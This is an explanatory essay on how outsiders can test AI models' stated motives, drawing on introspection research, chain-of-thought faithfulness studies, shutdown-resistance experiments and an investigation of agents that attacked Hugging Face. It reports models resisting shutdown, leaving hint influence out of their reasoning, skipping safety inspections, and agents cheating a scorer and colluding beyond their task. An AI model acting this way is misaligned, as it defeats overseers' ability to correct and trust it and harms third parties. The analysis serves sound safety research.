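A statement about a motive can be right in one sense and wrong in another. Suppose the model books quiet hotels only because the agency's website lists them first. If it writes "I choose quiet hotels because rest matters", the statement fits its choices and considerate character but is wrong about the internal state that caused the bookings.

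### Predicting oneself better than a stranger could

Nisbett and Wilson thought that a person's report shows self-awareness only if it is more accurate than an observer's guess. Researchers test language models for privileged access similarly, by checking whether a model predicts or describes itself better than a second model with the same evidence about it. They can make this comparison much fairer than psychologists can, because they can train the second model on thousands of examples of the first model's behaviour.

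In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) asked models to predict their own answers to hypothetical questions. For example, a model might be asked what the second letter of its answer would be if it had to continue a list of animals, or whether it would choose the option that makes more money. The models had to reply without writing out any reasoning. At first they did about as well as someone who always guesses the most common answer.

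The researchers then trained each model on examples of its own behaviour, and trained a second model on the same number of examples of the first model's behaviour. On unfamiliar tasks, Meta's Llama 70B predicted itself correctly 48.5% of the time, while OpenAI's GPT-4o, a more capable model, predicted Llama correctly only 31.8% of the time. With the roles reversed, GPT-4o predicted itself correctly 49.4% of the time and Llama predicted GPT-4o correctly 36.6% of the time. Training GPT-4o on more examples of Llama's behaviour didn't close the gap. In another experiment, the researchers trained GPT-4o to behave differently without telling it about the change, and its predictions then matched its new behaviour better than its old.

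Binder and colleagues suggest that a model does this by simulating itself. It works out its answer internally, then reads off the second letter. That would be a kind of privileged access, since no other model can run quite the same calculation. But the model would learn only what it would do, not why. A woman can imagine a menu and predict that she will order fish without knowing why she likes it.

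The advantage also disappeared on a question much closer to motives. Models sometimes abandon a correct answer when a user asks "Are you sure?" This is a form of *sycophancy*, the tendency to please the user at the expense of accuracy. Llama predicted with 74.5% accuracy whether it would do this, and GPT-4o predicted Llama's behavior with 76.5% accuracy. A warning about a model's sycophancy would be very useful to an outsider, but another model with the same data could provide it just as well.

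Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025) raised a more general problem in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*. GPT-4o and Llama differ in many ways, and a model may predict itself well simply because no other model is as similar to it. A woman's sister can also predict her better than a stranger can, without seeing into her mind. So the researchers compared models with very similar ones, including some that differed only in the random numbers used to start their training.

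The researchers used pairs of sentences that differed in a single word or feature, one grammatical and the other not. For each pair, they measured which sentence a model was more likely to produce, and separately asked it which was better English. If a model could introspect, its answers should have matched its own probabilities better than those of a nearly identical model. Across 21 models that anyone can download, the researchers found no such advantage. The models could do the task, since they usually favored the grammatical sentence by either method. But on the harder pairs their answers often disagreed with their own probabilities, which suggests that a model may use different knowledge to write sentences and to answer questions about them.

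These two studies conflict less than their titles suggest. Binder and colleagues found an advantage only after a lot of training in self-prediction, while Song and colleagues tested models without that training. Members of the public who ask a chat assistant about itself usually have no reason to think it was trained to answer accurately, so they should start from Song and colleagues' more sceptical finding.

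### Training a model to explain itself

If accurate self-description needs training, developers could provide it. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) did this in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*. They ran experiments on a model, then trained it to predict the results. For two of their three tasks, they used Qwen3-8B, a small model from Alibaba.

In one of these tasks, Qwen completed a sentence such as "Paris is the capital of". The researchers replaced some of its activations with those from the same sentence about Rome, and checked whether its answer changed. In another, they added a hint such as "Hint: B" to a multiple-choice question and checked whether Qwen would have answered differently without it. They then separately trained Qwen and a Llama model of similar size to predict Qwen's results.

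The table shows how often each model was right. To be fully correct, a model had to predict both whether the answer would change and what the new answer would be.

| Model explaining Qwen | Altered activations: fully correct | Altered activations: right about the answer | Removed hint: fully correct | Removed hint: right about the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, trained | 64% | 71% | 83% | 91% |
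| Llama, trained | 54% | 65% | 58% | 72% |
| Qwen, untrained | 5% | 19% | 9% | 35% |

Before training, Qwen predicted that removing the hint would change its answer in fewer than a tenth of cases, but the answer changed in about half. Its errors consistently made it look less influenced by the hint than it was. Training corrected most of this, and improved Qwen's predictions more than Llama's.

However, the study's main task supports Song and colleagues' point about resemblance. Li and colleagues trained several models to describe what kinds of text set off particular patterns inside Llama-3.1-8B. Llama-3.1-8B itself scored 76 out of 100, its predecessor Llama-3-8B scored 77, and Qwen scored 70. Li and colleagues think a model explains another well when their activations are similar. "Privileged" access may therefore extend to closely related models.

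An outsider can use an accurate explanation from any model. The trained explanations are useful because the researchers checked them against experiments, so she knows roughly how often they are right on that kind of question. Nobody has a comparable accuracy figure for answers to "Why do you care about safety?"

### Faithfulness and grounding

Even an accurate report may not come from introspection. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) gives the example of a model that describes itself as a transformer, the standard design for language models. The description is true, but the model gives it because its developer trained it to, not because it inspected its own design.

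Researchers therefore look for *faithfulness* and *grounding*. A model's report about its own decision-making is faithful if it matches how the model actually decides, and grounded if the process it describes also causes the report. An ungrounded report may be accurate today but stay the same after the motive is gone, whereas a grounded one should change when the motive changes.

In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) found a way to study both. They began by inventing 100 characters with hidden tastes. One of them, Prometheus, chooses between hotels. His taste consists of five numbers between −100 and 100, which represent how much he cares about distance to the city centre, room size, guest rating, noise and the age of the building. To score a hotel, the researchers rescale each feature to run from 0 to 1, multiply it by its number and add up the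 results. Prometheus chooses the hotel with the higher total.

For example, suppose Prometheus's number is 40 for room size, −100 for noise and 0 for everything else. A large, noisy hotel with a room size of 0.8 and a noise level of 0.6 scores 32 − 60 = −28. A small, quiet one with a room size of 0.3 and a noise level of 0.2 scores 12 − 20 = −8, so he chooses the small one. The researchers picked the numbers at random, so common sense about hotels wouldn't reveal them.

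The researchers trained a larger Qwen model, Qwen3-32B, to make each character's choices. The training data contained only pairs of options and the right choice between them, not the five numbers, and the researchers never trained the model to describe its preferences. In separate conversations, they asked the model how heavily it weighed each feature. It couldn't see its earlier choices, so it couldn't work out the answer from them.

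The researchers then inferred from the model's choices how much weight it actually gave each feature. They compared these weights with the hidden ones to measure how well the model had learned to choose, and with its reports to measure how faithful the reports were. Both measures are correlations, and 1 means perfect agreement.

After 1,000 steps of training, the model chose well (0.82), but the faithfulness of its reports about its choices was only 0.25. After 3,000 steps, its choices were only a little better (0.92), but faithfulness had risen to 0.83. The model therefore acted on preferences it couldn't report at first, then became able to report them without being trained to. Smaller Qwen models learned to choose about as well but never learned to describe these preferences. Two of them tended to report the opposite of their actual preferences, and the researchers can't yet explain why.

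The faithful version of the large model seems to have stored the preferences in earlier layers. The researchers suspect that a model can report a preference only if the preference is available before the layers that produce the wording. To test this, they took a 40-layer model that had failed to report its preferences and trained only its first 10, 15 or 20 layers. Its reports became much more faithful.

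Finally, the researchers looked for a sign of grounding that didn't depend on reading the reports. They trained 32 pairs of models, with both members of each pair trained on the same new character. Both chose well, but only one described its choices faithfully. For each model, the researchers estimated how much each trained component contributed to choosing and to reporting, and compared the two patterns. On a scale where 1 means the same pattern and 0 means no relation, the faithful models averaged 0.34 and the unfaithful ones 0.08. The researchers also switched on only the components that mattered most for one task and gave the model the other task. Faithful models needed 8 to 12 times fewer components than unfaithful ones to recover the same share of the training's effect.

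This is good evidence that the choices and the reports had a common cause in the faithful models. An outsider who saw only the choices could hardly have told which models' reports were reliable.

The setting is very narrow, though. A chat assistant's reasons for refusing a request are unlikely to be a sum of five numbers, and this model was reporting on choices it made for invented characters, not for itself. The two groups' scores also overlapped. Atkinson and colleagues regard a high score as good evidence that a model's reports are faithful, but they don't regard a low score as strong evidence that the reports are unfaithful. They point out that an accurate model with a low score might be a "correct confabulator", which gives the right answer by a process unconnected to its choices. They could validate their measure only because they had planted the preferences themselves, and nobody has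 planted a known list of motives in Claude or ChatGPT.

### Planting a thought

Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, tested grounding more directly by changing Claude's internal state and checking whether its reports changed too. To plant the idea of capital letters, for example, he recorded Claude's activations while it read text in capitals and subtracted its activations for a comparison text. He then added the difference to Claude's activations while asking whether it noticed an injected thought. In one case, Claude Opus 4.1 replied that it did, and that the thought seemed to be about loudness or shouting. It had not yet written anything from which it could have guessed this.

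Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and correctly named an injected idea about 20% of the time when Lindsey injected it in the best place and at the best strength. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (Ferrara, 2026) notes that the models raised no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection. So when Claude reported an injected thought, that was good evidence that there was one, but the lack of a report was almost no evidence either way. Lindsey adds that he could verify only that Claude had detected the idea and named it correctly. Claude may have made up further details, such as the thought being "overly intense".

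Another of Lindsey's experiments bears more directly on motives. He put the word "bread" into one of Claude's replies, where it made no sense, and then asked whether Claude had meant to say it. Claude usually called it an accident. But if he also injected the idea of bread into Claude's activations before that reply, Claude accepted the word as intentional. Its answer apparently depended on its earlier internal state, as a grounded report should. The answer was still wrong, because Lindsey had supplied both the word and the apparent intention. Johansson and Hall's subjects similarly explained choices they had never made.

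Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, suspected that the models were only noticing that something was odd. Only Anthropic can alter Claude's activations, so they repeated the experiment on models that anyone can download. In some trials they injected ideas, and in others they left the activations alone and told the model in writing that it was obsessed with a certain subject.

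Two of the models, Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B, detected injections roughly as Claude had, but they often mistook the written instructions for injected thoughts. They still couldn't tell the two apart when the researchers offered "someone manipulated the text" as a possible answer. Such a model might be useful for signaling that something is influencing it, but it would be a poor source on where its motives came from, because it couldn't reliably distinguish an internal fixation from a written instruction.

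Singh and colleagues also argue that even a model that passed their test might not be introspecting in the strict sense. A simple rule that printed "my activations were altered" whenever some number got too large would detect many injections without representing the model's state as a state. This distinction matters to a theory of introspection, but much less to an outsider, who mainly needs the model to report an alteration when there is one and not otherwise.

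Researchers also disagree about how much the models detect. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) argues that they can tell that something has happened but not which idea researchers injected. *Latent Introspection* (2026) is more favourable, and presents evidence that models can detect an idea injected into an earlier message.

Ferrara's own results are the most negative. He altered the activations of eight downloadable models, each with at most 15 billion weights, and asked them whether anything had changed. They scored 0.5007 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Yet the information was present in the activations of two of the models, where a simple statistical test detected the change 75% and 96% of the time. A model he had trained to report such changes answered all 200 test cases correctly, including the half that involved no change.

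These models are much smaller than the leading commercial ones, so the result doesn't refute Lindsey's. He found that the most capable models he tested did best, and much more capable ones have appeared since. But Ferrara shows that a model can contain the answer to a question about itself and still not give it. An investigator with access to the activations may learn more by reading them than by asking the model.

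### Reports that follow the wording

The text a model reads could also influence its reports, even in ordinary use, where no researcher is injecting ideas into it. *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance* (Szeider, 2026) tested four leading commercial models of late 2025: GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4. Each was given the impossible task of submitting data to a checking system that rejected every attempt and required something new each time. At each step, the models had to rate their own state from 1 (at ease) to 7 (maximum distress).

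The models could also use a tool that did nothing for the task but was described as relieving "processing strain" and returning the system to a neutral state. After they used it, their ratings of distress fell by an average of 1.17 points, although none of the 200 runs in the study succeeded. In one typical case, Opus went from "frustrated" and a rating of 5 to "cautiously optimistic" and a rating of 3. A tool with a neutral description had a much smaller effect. Szeider then told the models that the language about strain was cosmetic and that they should rate only their progress, but the effect persisted in at least two of the four models.

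Szeider accepts that the reports might have been faithful. The soothing words could have changed some internal state, much as a sugar pill can make a patient feel better, and the models could then have described that state correctly. Even then, the ratings were a poor guide to how the task was going. He also required the models to give a number at every step, and they may have had no stable state for it to measure.

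He used this method to ask about states, but an outsider can also use it to ask about motives. She can ask a model for its reasons in several ways, changing only details that shouldn't matter, such as whether the question sounds admiring or suspicious. If the reasons change with the tone, she shouldn't rely on them. If they stay the same, the model may be reporting a stable motive, or it may have learned to give the same answer however it is asked.

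### When the developer wrote the answer

The second possibility is a serious one for questions about safety, because developers train models on what to say about safety. In January 2026 Anthropic published Claude's constitution, a long document that describes the values and character the company wants Claude to have. Anthropic uses it in training, and much of it explains the company's reasoning. For example, Anthropic argues that Claude shouldn't undermine human oversight at present because training is imperfect, so a model could have bad values without being aware of it. Anthropic also defends its own work on frontier AI on the grounds that powerful AI is probably coming anyway.

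These reasons Claude gives are ones its developer wrote and trained it on, but they may still be Claude's own. A child can learn from her parents both to be honest and why honesty matters, and grow up to be honest for that reason. Training could likewise have given Claude a concern for oversight that now drives its behaviour. But Claude would very probably give the same answer if training had taught it only the words. The likelihood ratio is therefore close to 1, so the answer should hardly change anyone's mind about what motivates Claude.

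Anthropic concedes much of this in the constitution. It says that training on the document shapes Claude's endorsement of it, so the company doesn't treat that endorsement as strong evidence that it got things right.

OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, which it first published in 2024 and has revised several times. It reads more like a rule book, and much of it is about whose instructions a model should follow when they conflict. OpenAI says that its models shouldn't pursue revenue for the company, or their own survival, as goals in themselves. Suppose a user asks ChatGPT whether it recommended a paid subscription in order to make money for OpenAI, and it says no. A model that had learned to follow the rule would give that answer, but so would one that had learned to steer people towards subscriptions and had separately learned what the rule says. The user would learn more by checking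 how often ChatGPT recommends OpenAI's products when a competitor's would do as well.

An outsider can use both documents for a different purpose, to compare the models' conduct with how the developer publicly says it wants them to behave, as she would compare a company's conduct with its safety policy. A large gap would show that the training had failed or that the developer had aimed at something else.

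Some people go further and ask a model about its developer's motives, such as whether Anthropic is sincere about safety. Claude wasn't at Anthropic's board meetings, and its knowledge of the company's motives comes mainly from published text and from training that Anthropic controlled. Claude's agreement with Amodei's essays therefore gives little new evidence to someone who has already read them. Even if Claude could introspect perfectly, it would learn only about its own motives.

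Claude's criticism of Anthropic is only slightly better evidence. A statement against the developer's interest normally deserves more weight, but Anthropic also says in the constitution that Claude should assess the company as candidly as it would anyone else, so the candour is trained too. If Claude points to a document or an inconsistency, the outsider should check it where she can, since the argument is as good or bad as it would be from anyone else.

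Training a model to explain itself doesn't have to make it recite memorised explanations. In *Introspective Coupling*, Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) trained models to explain how their answers depended on things like a hint or a description of the user. They took the correct explanations from an earlier version of each model. They also trained each model to stay close to its earlier behaviour, though it still changed a little. If a model had only memorised the explanations, it should have kept describing the earlier version. But where the two versions behaved differently, the explanations fitted the current version 63% to 82% of the time, depending on the task. When the researchers left out the training that limited the change in behaviour, the explanations fitted the earlier version better.

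Guo and colleagues obtained their explanations by testing what a model did with and without the hint, whereas Anthropic wrote the constitution's reasons for oversight as a statement of what Claude ought to value. This difference is important because a model can learn such a statement whether or not it matches the model's behaviour.

A developer, or an outside evaluator with enough access, could adapt their method to test whether a model's stated reasons for behaving safely reflect its motives. They could train a copy of the model to act less cautiously, without training it on any statements about itself, and then ask the copy why it supports human oversight. If the copy's account changed along with its behavior, that would be some evidence that the original's account is connected to what drives it. If the copy gave the same reasons while switching off its own monitoring, nobody should put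 much weight on the original's account.

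## Checking an AI system's reason for a particular act

An outsider who can't train a copy of a model can still check its reason for a single decision. Suppose the travel agency's model books the Garden Hotel instead of the cheaper Station Hotel, and writes that it chose the Garden because it is quieter. The outsider can give it the same request with the two noise ratings swapped. If it now books the Station, noise made a difference. If it still books the Garden, she can change something it didn't mention, such as which hotel comes first in the list. Courts ask a similar question in the same-decision test, but a judge can't rerun a school board's decision and has to work out what the board would have done.

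### Running the decision again

One rerun proves little because most chat models choose their words partly at random, so the same request can produce different bookings. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) note in *From Plausible to Actionable* that a missing comma can alter a model's answer, and that asking for an explanation may affect the decision itself. So the outsider should repeat the original request many times without asking for reasons, and also try rewordings that shouldn't matter. Suppose the model books the Garden in 90 of 100 runs of the original request, 87 of 100 with trivial rewordings, and only 20 of 100 with the noise ratings swapped. In that case, noise had a large effect that chance or wording can't explain.

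Swapping the ratings is better than deleting them. Herrewijnen and colleagues note that a model may still label a text as positive or negative after researchers remove every word that expresses a feeling. Similarly, without noise ratings, the travel model might infer from the name that a place called the Garden is quiet. If the swap changes nothing, noise may still have played a part, because the model may have had two sufficient reasons, like the hospital's board.

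### Hints that models don't mention

Many models now write out their reasoning, called the *chain of thought*, before they answer. This looks like better evidence than an explanation written afterwards, because the model produces it while reaching its decision. Researchers have tested it by adding something to a question that could sway the answer, then checking whether the reasoning mentions it.

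In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 and an early Claude model multiple-choice questions with misleading cues. Some prompts included several worked examples in which the right answer was always (A), and others suggested an answer. The cues lowered accuracy by as much as 36%. The models wrote plausible arguments for the wrong answers and almost never mentioned the cue, much as shoppers had explained their choice among identical stockings without mentioning the stockings' position.

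Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic ran a similar test in 2025 on models trained to reason at length. They asked each question with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured a certain answer. When a model switched to the hinted answer, they checked whether its chain of thought acknowledged the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it in 25% of those cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%.

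This invented example shows how such a percentage is calculated. A researcher asks a model 200 four-option questions, then asks them again with a hint pointing to an option the model didn't choose. The model switches to the hinted option on 60 questions. Its chain of thought mentions the hint in 15 of those 60 cases, or 25%.

Some of those 60 answers would have changed without the hint. To estimate how many, the researcher can count how often the model switches to either of the two options on each question that were neither its first answer nor the hinted one. Suppose it does so on 24 questions. The hint didn't point to those options, so these switches were random, about 12 per option. About 12 of the 60 switches to the hinted option were therefore probably random too, which leaves 48 that the hint caused. If all 15 mentions belong to those 48, the corrected rate is 15/48, or 31%. Chen and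 colleagues made a correction of this kind.

Newer models vary a great deal in how often they acknowledge that a hint changed their answer. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) gave the same six types of hint to 12 models that anyone can download, including leading ones from early 2026. The hints changed 10,276 answers. ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash acknowledged them in 39.7% of cases and DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale in 89.9%. A model's family and training predicted its acknowledgment rate better than its size did. On average, the models acknowledged hints least often when the hints appealed to consistency (35.5%) or to agreement with the user (53.9%).

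These figures depend partly on how the cases are classified. Young found that three automatic methods of classifying the same cases gave rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) explicitly distinguishes mentioning a hint from admitting its influence. For example, a model can write that a professor favours C, claim to set this aside, and then choose C.

An outsider who can read only a model's final answer, and not its chain of thought, misses most of the evidence that it acknowledged a hint. In a simple keyword count, Young found signs of acknowledgement in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the final answers. He suggests that the models recognise the hint and suppress it, but they may only be leaving it out because final answers are usually short.

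*Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?* (Tafveez, 2026) tested more powerful models (GPT-5.5, o3, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 4.6). Each model had to decide whether to inspect safety evidence before launching a system in a field such as healthcare or fraud detection. A successful launch earned 100 points, a failed one lost 150, and cancelling earned nothing. Inspecting the evidence often reduced the score too. The study examined the short explanations the models gave with their decisions, not their chains of thought.

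The models nearly always explained themselves in terms of expected value, weighing each outcome by its probability. An outsider can check that claim with arithmetic. Suppose inspection deducts 30 points and any problem would make the launch fail. With a 10% chance of a problem, launching without inspecting gains 75 points on average. Inspecting first, and cancelling if there is a problem, gains 60, so the model should skip the inspection. With a 70% chance of a problem, launching without inspecting loses 75 points on average and inspecting breaks even, so the model should inspect.

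The models' decisions changed much less than this. Raising the probability from 10% to 70% increased the inspection rate by 13 percentage points for o3, 14 for GPT-5.5 and 21 for Sonnet. Opus inspected nearly every time regardless of the probability. A somewhat weaker effect is reasonable, because many of the problems in the test were minor and inspection was sometimes free. So Tafveez also changed one detail at a time in cases where a model had skipped the inspection.

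| Change | Share of skipped inspections reversed |
|---|---|
| Make inspection free | 91–100% |
| Make the possible harm more severe | 79–100% |
| Raise the chance of a problem to 70% | o3 9%, GPT-5.5 19%, Sonnet 30%, Opus 66% |

He chose cases where each change could plausibly matter, so the table shows which changes can alter a decision, not how often they do. The models often cited probability, though it had little effect on most models' decisions. The way the scenario presented the evidence could also change a close decision, but the explanations mostly left this out. Someone who took the explanations at face value would overestimate how strongly a model responds to a warning that a problem is likely.

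### Survival or an unfinished task

Changing one detail of the scenario works well when the outsider already has a list of candidate motives. Sometimes two different motives would produce the same act, and she needs a new scenario in which they would produce different acts.

In 2025 Palisade Research reported that some AI models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism. The models were working through maths problems when a message said that asking for the next one would shut them down. The sabotage looked like self-preservation, but Rajamanoharan and Nanda suspected that the models were confused about which instruction took priority, since obeying the shutdown meant leaving the maths unfinished. They compared the two explanations in Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, using 1,000 runs of Gemini 2.5 Pro for each version of the scenario.

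| Version | If it wants to survive | If it is unsure which instruction wins | Gemini complied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shutdown interrupts the maths | Resists | Often resists | 7% |
| Instructions also say to allow shutdown | Resists | Resists less | 84% |
| Instructions put shutdown above the maths | Resists | Complies | 100% |
| Same, but the model will be wiped and replaced | Resists harder | Complies | 100% |
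| Shutdown comes after the maths | Resists | Complies | 100% |

The 7% makes Gemini seem more resistant than it was, because the researchers counted a run as compliant only if the model asked for the next problem at once. A model that first tried to save its answers counted as resisting. But the last three rows fit the confusion theory much better than the survival theory. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied every time in those three versions.

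Rajamanoharan and Nanda don't claim to have ruled out a mild preference for survival. Palisade's clarified instructions reduced resistance but didn't end it, and the Google DeepMind researchers confirmed that those instructions worked less well than theirs. Palisade's larger study, *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, covers more than 100,000 trials on 13 models. Resistance depended on how strong and clear the instruction was, and on where it appeared in the model's instructions.

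A commenter on the Google DeepMind post thought the confusion theory missed the reason people worry about shutdown, which is that avoiding it helps with almost any goal. The commenter argued that a model that resists shutdown to finish its maths is reasoning in exactly that way, and that clear instructions may outweigh this reasoning without removing it. One of the researchers replied that avoiding shutdown to finish one assigned task is different from having learned to seek survival in general, and that the experiment gave no evidence that the model had learned to seek survival in general.

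The researcher and the commenter mostly agree about why Gemini resisted shutdown but disagree about what to expect next. The researcher has the better case on this experiment, because a general wish to survive should have shown up when the model learned it would be wiped. The commenter is right that the result isn't very reassuring, because a model that resists shutdown only to finish its work may resist again whenever somebody forgets to say which instruction takes priority.

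Tafveez used the same approach to test for wilful ignorance, in which a model avoids finding out about a problem because it would then have to fix it. When inspection was free and created no duties, all four models always inspected. When a finding would create a duty to fix the problem and might also delay or cancel the launch, o3 inspected only 40% of the time. When he kept the duty but removed the threat of cancellation, o3 inspected 86% of the time, so the threat to the launch accounted for most of the skipped inspections. In a separate set of cases, however, removing the duty reversed 64% of o3's decisions to skip, so its motive is less clear than those of the other models.

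### Tracing the calculation

Some false explanations would go undetected no matter how many times the system was rerun. In March 2025, Anthropic researchers studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. They built a more readable approximation of the model's inner workings and traced which parts influenced the answer. One part produced a rough estimate of the sum, near 92. Another computed only the last digit, which must be 5 because 6 plus 9 is 15. Combining the two results gave 95.

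When the researchers asked Claude how it got the answer, it described the method children learn at school: add 6 and 9 to make 15, carry the 1, then add the tens. That method also gives 95, so changing the numbers wouldn't expose the mismatch as long as Claude kept getting its sums right. The researchers think Claude learned to describe addition from people's descriptions of it, but had to develop its own way of adding in training. Claude had no apparent reason to deceive anyone, so its inaccurate description is closer to confabulation than to lying.

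The tracing also has limits. Because the researchers worked with an approximation of the model, they had to check their account by altering parts of the real model and watching the effect. They said the method gave a satisfying picture for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. It also requires the model's weights, which most companies keep secret. And the example traced here was a sum, which is much simpler than a decision to refuse a request or break a rule.

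In *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals*, Im, Oldfield and colleagues (2026) bring this work closer to motives by studying how a suggestion shapes reasoning that never mentions it, using two small downloadable models. They take a response that a model has already written, add a suggestion to the question, and calculate how it would have changed the model's probabilities for each next word. Because the response stays the same, random variation between runs can't affect the comparison. They then trace where the suggestion acts inside the model and test their guesses by replacing activations.

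### Why OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face

Investigators of a real incident usually have only the records it left to work from. About 700 of OpenAI's agents joined the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face while taking a test of hacking skill. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* gives the early explanation, that they wanted to steal solutions to the test. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concluded instead that the attack "seemed primarily motivated by" a wish to understand the scorer, the program that would mark the agents' work.

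Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI. They had about 1,300 records of individual agents' actions, including chains of thought, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent each other without permission. To study motive, they focused on 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. An AI system tagged every motive it found in each agent's record. It tagged 97 agents as seeking information about the scorer or access to it, 89 as seeking solutions or records of other agents' attempts, 25 as following another agent's assignment, and 21 as helping their peers. When asked to pick one main motive per agent, it chose the scorer-related motive for about 60% and seeking solutions or records for about 30%.

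Those tags alone are weak evidence, since nearly every agent had both of the leading ones. METR says the two motives were often hard to tell apart and that it had no time to inspect the classifications closely. The agents' situation is better evidence for METR's conclusion. Many had received tasks that were impossible to complete in the intended way, and many were confident of this. They had already worked out how to produce the right final answer, but they believed the scorer would read the record of their actions and fail any agent that had reached the answer improperly. Knowing how the scorer worked would help an agent in that position much more than a stolen solution would. Before the attack, most of the agents' joint work aimed to fool the scorer or tamper with what it would see.

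They were wrong about the scorer, because OpenAI hadn't switched on any such check. Like Othello, they acted on a false belief, so an investigator who looked only at how the test actually worked would have had trouble explaining the attack.

Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) cites OpenAI's own finding that 93% of the tasks agents discussed with each other were among the hardest 22%. This supports the view that difficulty drove the agents to cheat, but it doesn't show whether they wanted solutions or the scorer, because either could help an agent stuck on a hard task.

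METR had good reason to take the chains of thought seriously. The agents tried to disguise their actions but not their reasoning, apparently because they thought the scorer wouldn't read it. Many wrote plainly that the attack was outside their task, and such admissions are more credible than a justification written for a judge.

The analysis was less reliable than the records. METR relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of the records, and about 5% of the agents also ran on Sol. METR found that Sol often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. This bias could have favoured METR's conclusion, because "studying the scorer" sounds a little more innocent than "stealing the answers".

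The investigators also couldn't test the conclusion by changing the scenario. About 95% of the agents ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had shut down and encrypted. With access to that model, the investigators could have put copies in the same position, given some the scorer's code and others the solutions, and seen which still targeted Hugging Face. In a discussion of the report on the forum LessWrong, *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior, reasoning*, readers complained about the lack of such experiments and about OpenAI's power to redact. METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions except where noted in the report.

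METR's conclusion is therefore more likely than the early one, mainly because a solution would have done little for an agent whose task was impossible. But it covers only most of the agents in one hour of the attack, and some may have joined mainly because others asked them to.

### Suspicious models and silent ones

A model may behave differently if it realises that a scenario is a test. Among the runs in which Gemini didn't comply at once, its reasoning treated the shutdown message as a possible part of the puzzle 33% of the time, and 89% of the time when the instructions had told it to allow shutdown. This makes both resistance and compliance weaker evidence, since a model may resist a shutdown it takes for a puzzle without any wish to survive, or might accept a fake shutdown but still resist a real one.

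Researchers can vary suspicion too, however, by making a scenario more or less realistic and seeing whether the act changes. They can also compare runs in which the model voices suspicion with runs in which it doesn't. Real incidents also help. The agents that attacked Hugging Face knew they were taking a test, but METR checked a sample of 10 to 30 records and found no agent that had concluded the attack was an intended part of the test.

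Even if models leave out most of what influences them, as the hint experiments suggest, their reasoning may still be worth reading. The usual argument, which Young also reports, is that a chain of thought can be informative without being complete. In the invented example, the hint caused 48 of the 200 answers, and the model mentioned it in 15 of those cases. Suppose it also mentioned the hint in 3 of the other 152. The hint would then have caused 15 of the 18 answers where the model mentioned it, compared with 33 of the 182 where it didn't.

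| What the researcher sees | Cases | Hint caused the answer | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any chain of thought | 200 | 48 | 24% |
| One that mentions the hint | 18 | 15 | 83% |
| One that doesn't | 182 | 33 | 18% |

The probability that the hint was responsible rises from 24% to 83% if the chain of thought mentions it, but falls only to 18% if it doesn't. So an outsider can learn a lot when a chain of thought mentions an influence, but should be reassured very little when it doesn't.

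This holds only while the model has no incentive to leave out its reasons. Young describes an experiment by Chen and colleagues in which a model learned in training to exploit hints for reward but mentioned them less than 2% of the time. According to METR, OpenAI tries to avoid training its models on their chains of thought, which is one reason the July records were so frank. An outsider should ask whether a developer has ever rewarded or penalised a model for what it wrote in its chain of thought.

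### Is "motive" the right word?

Some researchers think that attributing motives to AI systems overstates what we know. In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Christopher Summerfield and colleagues compare studies of "scheming" AI with the attempts, mostly in the 1970s, to teach apes human language. The ape researchers relied too much on striking anecdotes, ran too few controlled comparisons, and described the animals in human terms that the evidence didn't support. Summerfield and colleagues see the same habits in AI research.

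The shutdown case supports these criticisms. The survival explanation was vivid but looked much weaker once somebody ran the controls. Some of the same criticism applies to METR's report, because an AI system picked out many of its anecdotes and the report had no comparison group for its judgement about motive.

But attributing a motive to a model can be a modest claim about what it would do if circumstances changed. Someone who says the agents wanted to understand the scorer is predicting that most of them would have left Hugging Face alone if OpenAI had published the scorer's code, and that prediction could be false. When one agent found the message board and wrote "OH MY GOD!", METR described this as excitement. An investigator can leave that excitement out of the explanation unless it would have changed what the agent did next.

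## Arranging trust when the motive stays unknown

Even from inside OpenAI, METR's investigators could say only that one motive for the Hugging Face attack seemed more likely than another. Most outsiders have less evidence, and many have to act anyway. A regulator, for example, must decide whether to accept a company's safety policy in place of a law. What these outsiders need to know depends partly on what trust is, which philosophers disagree about.

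### What trust needs to know

Annette Baier argued in 1986 that trusting people differs from merely relying on them, because trusting them means depending on their goodwill. Immanuel Kant's habits were so regular that his neighbours used him as a clock. If he had slept in, Baier wrote, he might have disappointed them, but he wouldn't have betrayed their trust. People who have stopped trusting one another can still rely on each other's fear, as shoppers do when they count on security guards to deter anyone from poisoning the food.

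Trust of Baier's kind depends on goodwill, which is a motive, so an outsider who can't settle a company's motives has no firm ground for it. She can still rely on the company for other reasons, such as its fear of lawsuits. Much the same is true of an AI system. A customer of the travel agency may find that its model books good hotels and can count on it, as Kant's neighbours counted on him, without knowing whether it has anything like goodwill towards her.

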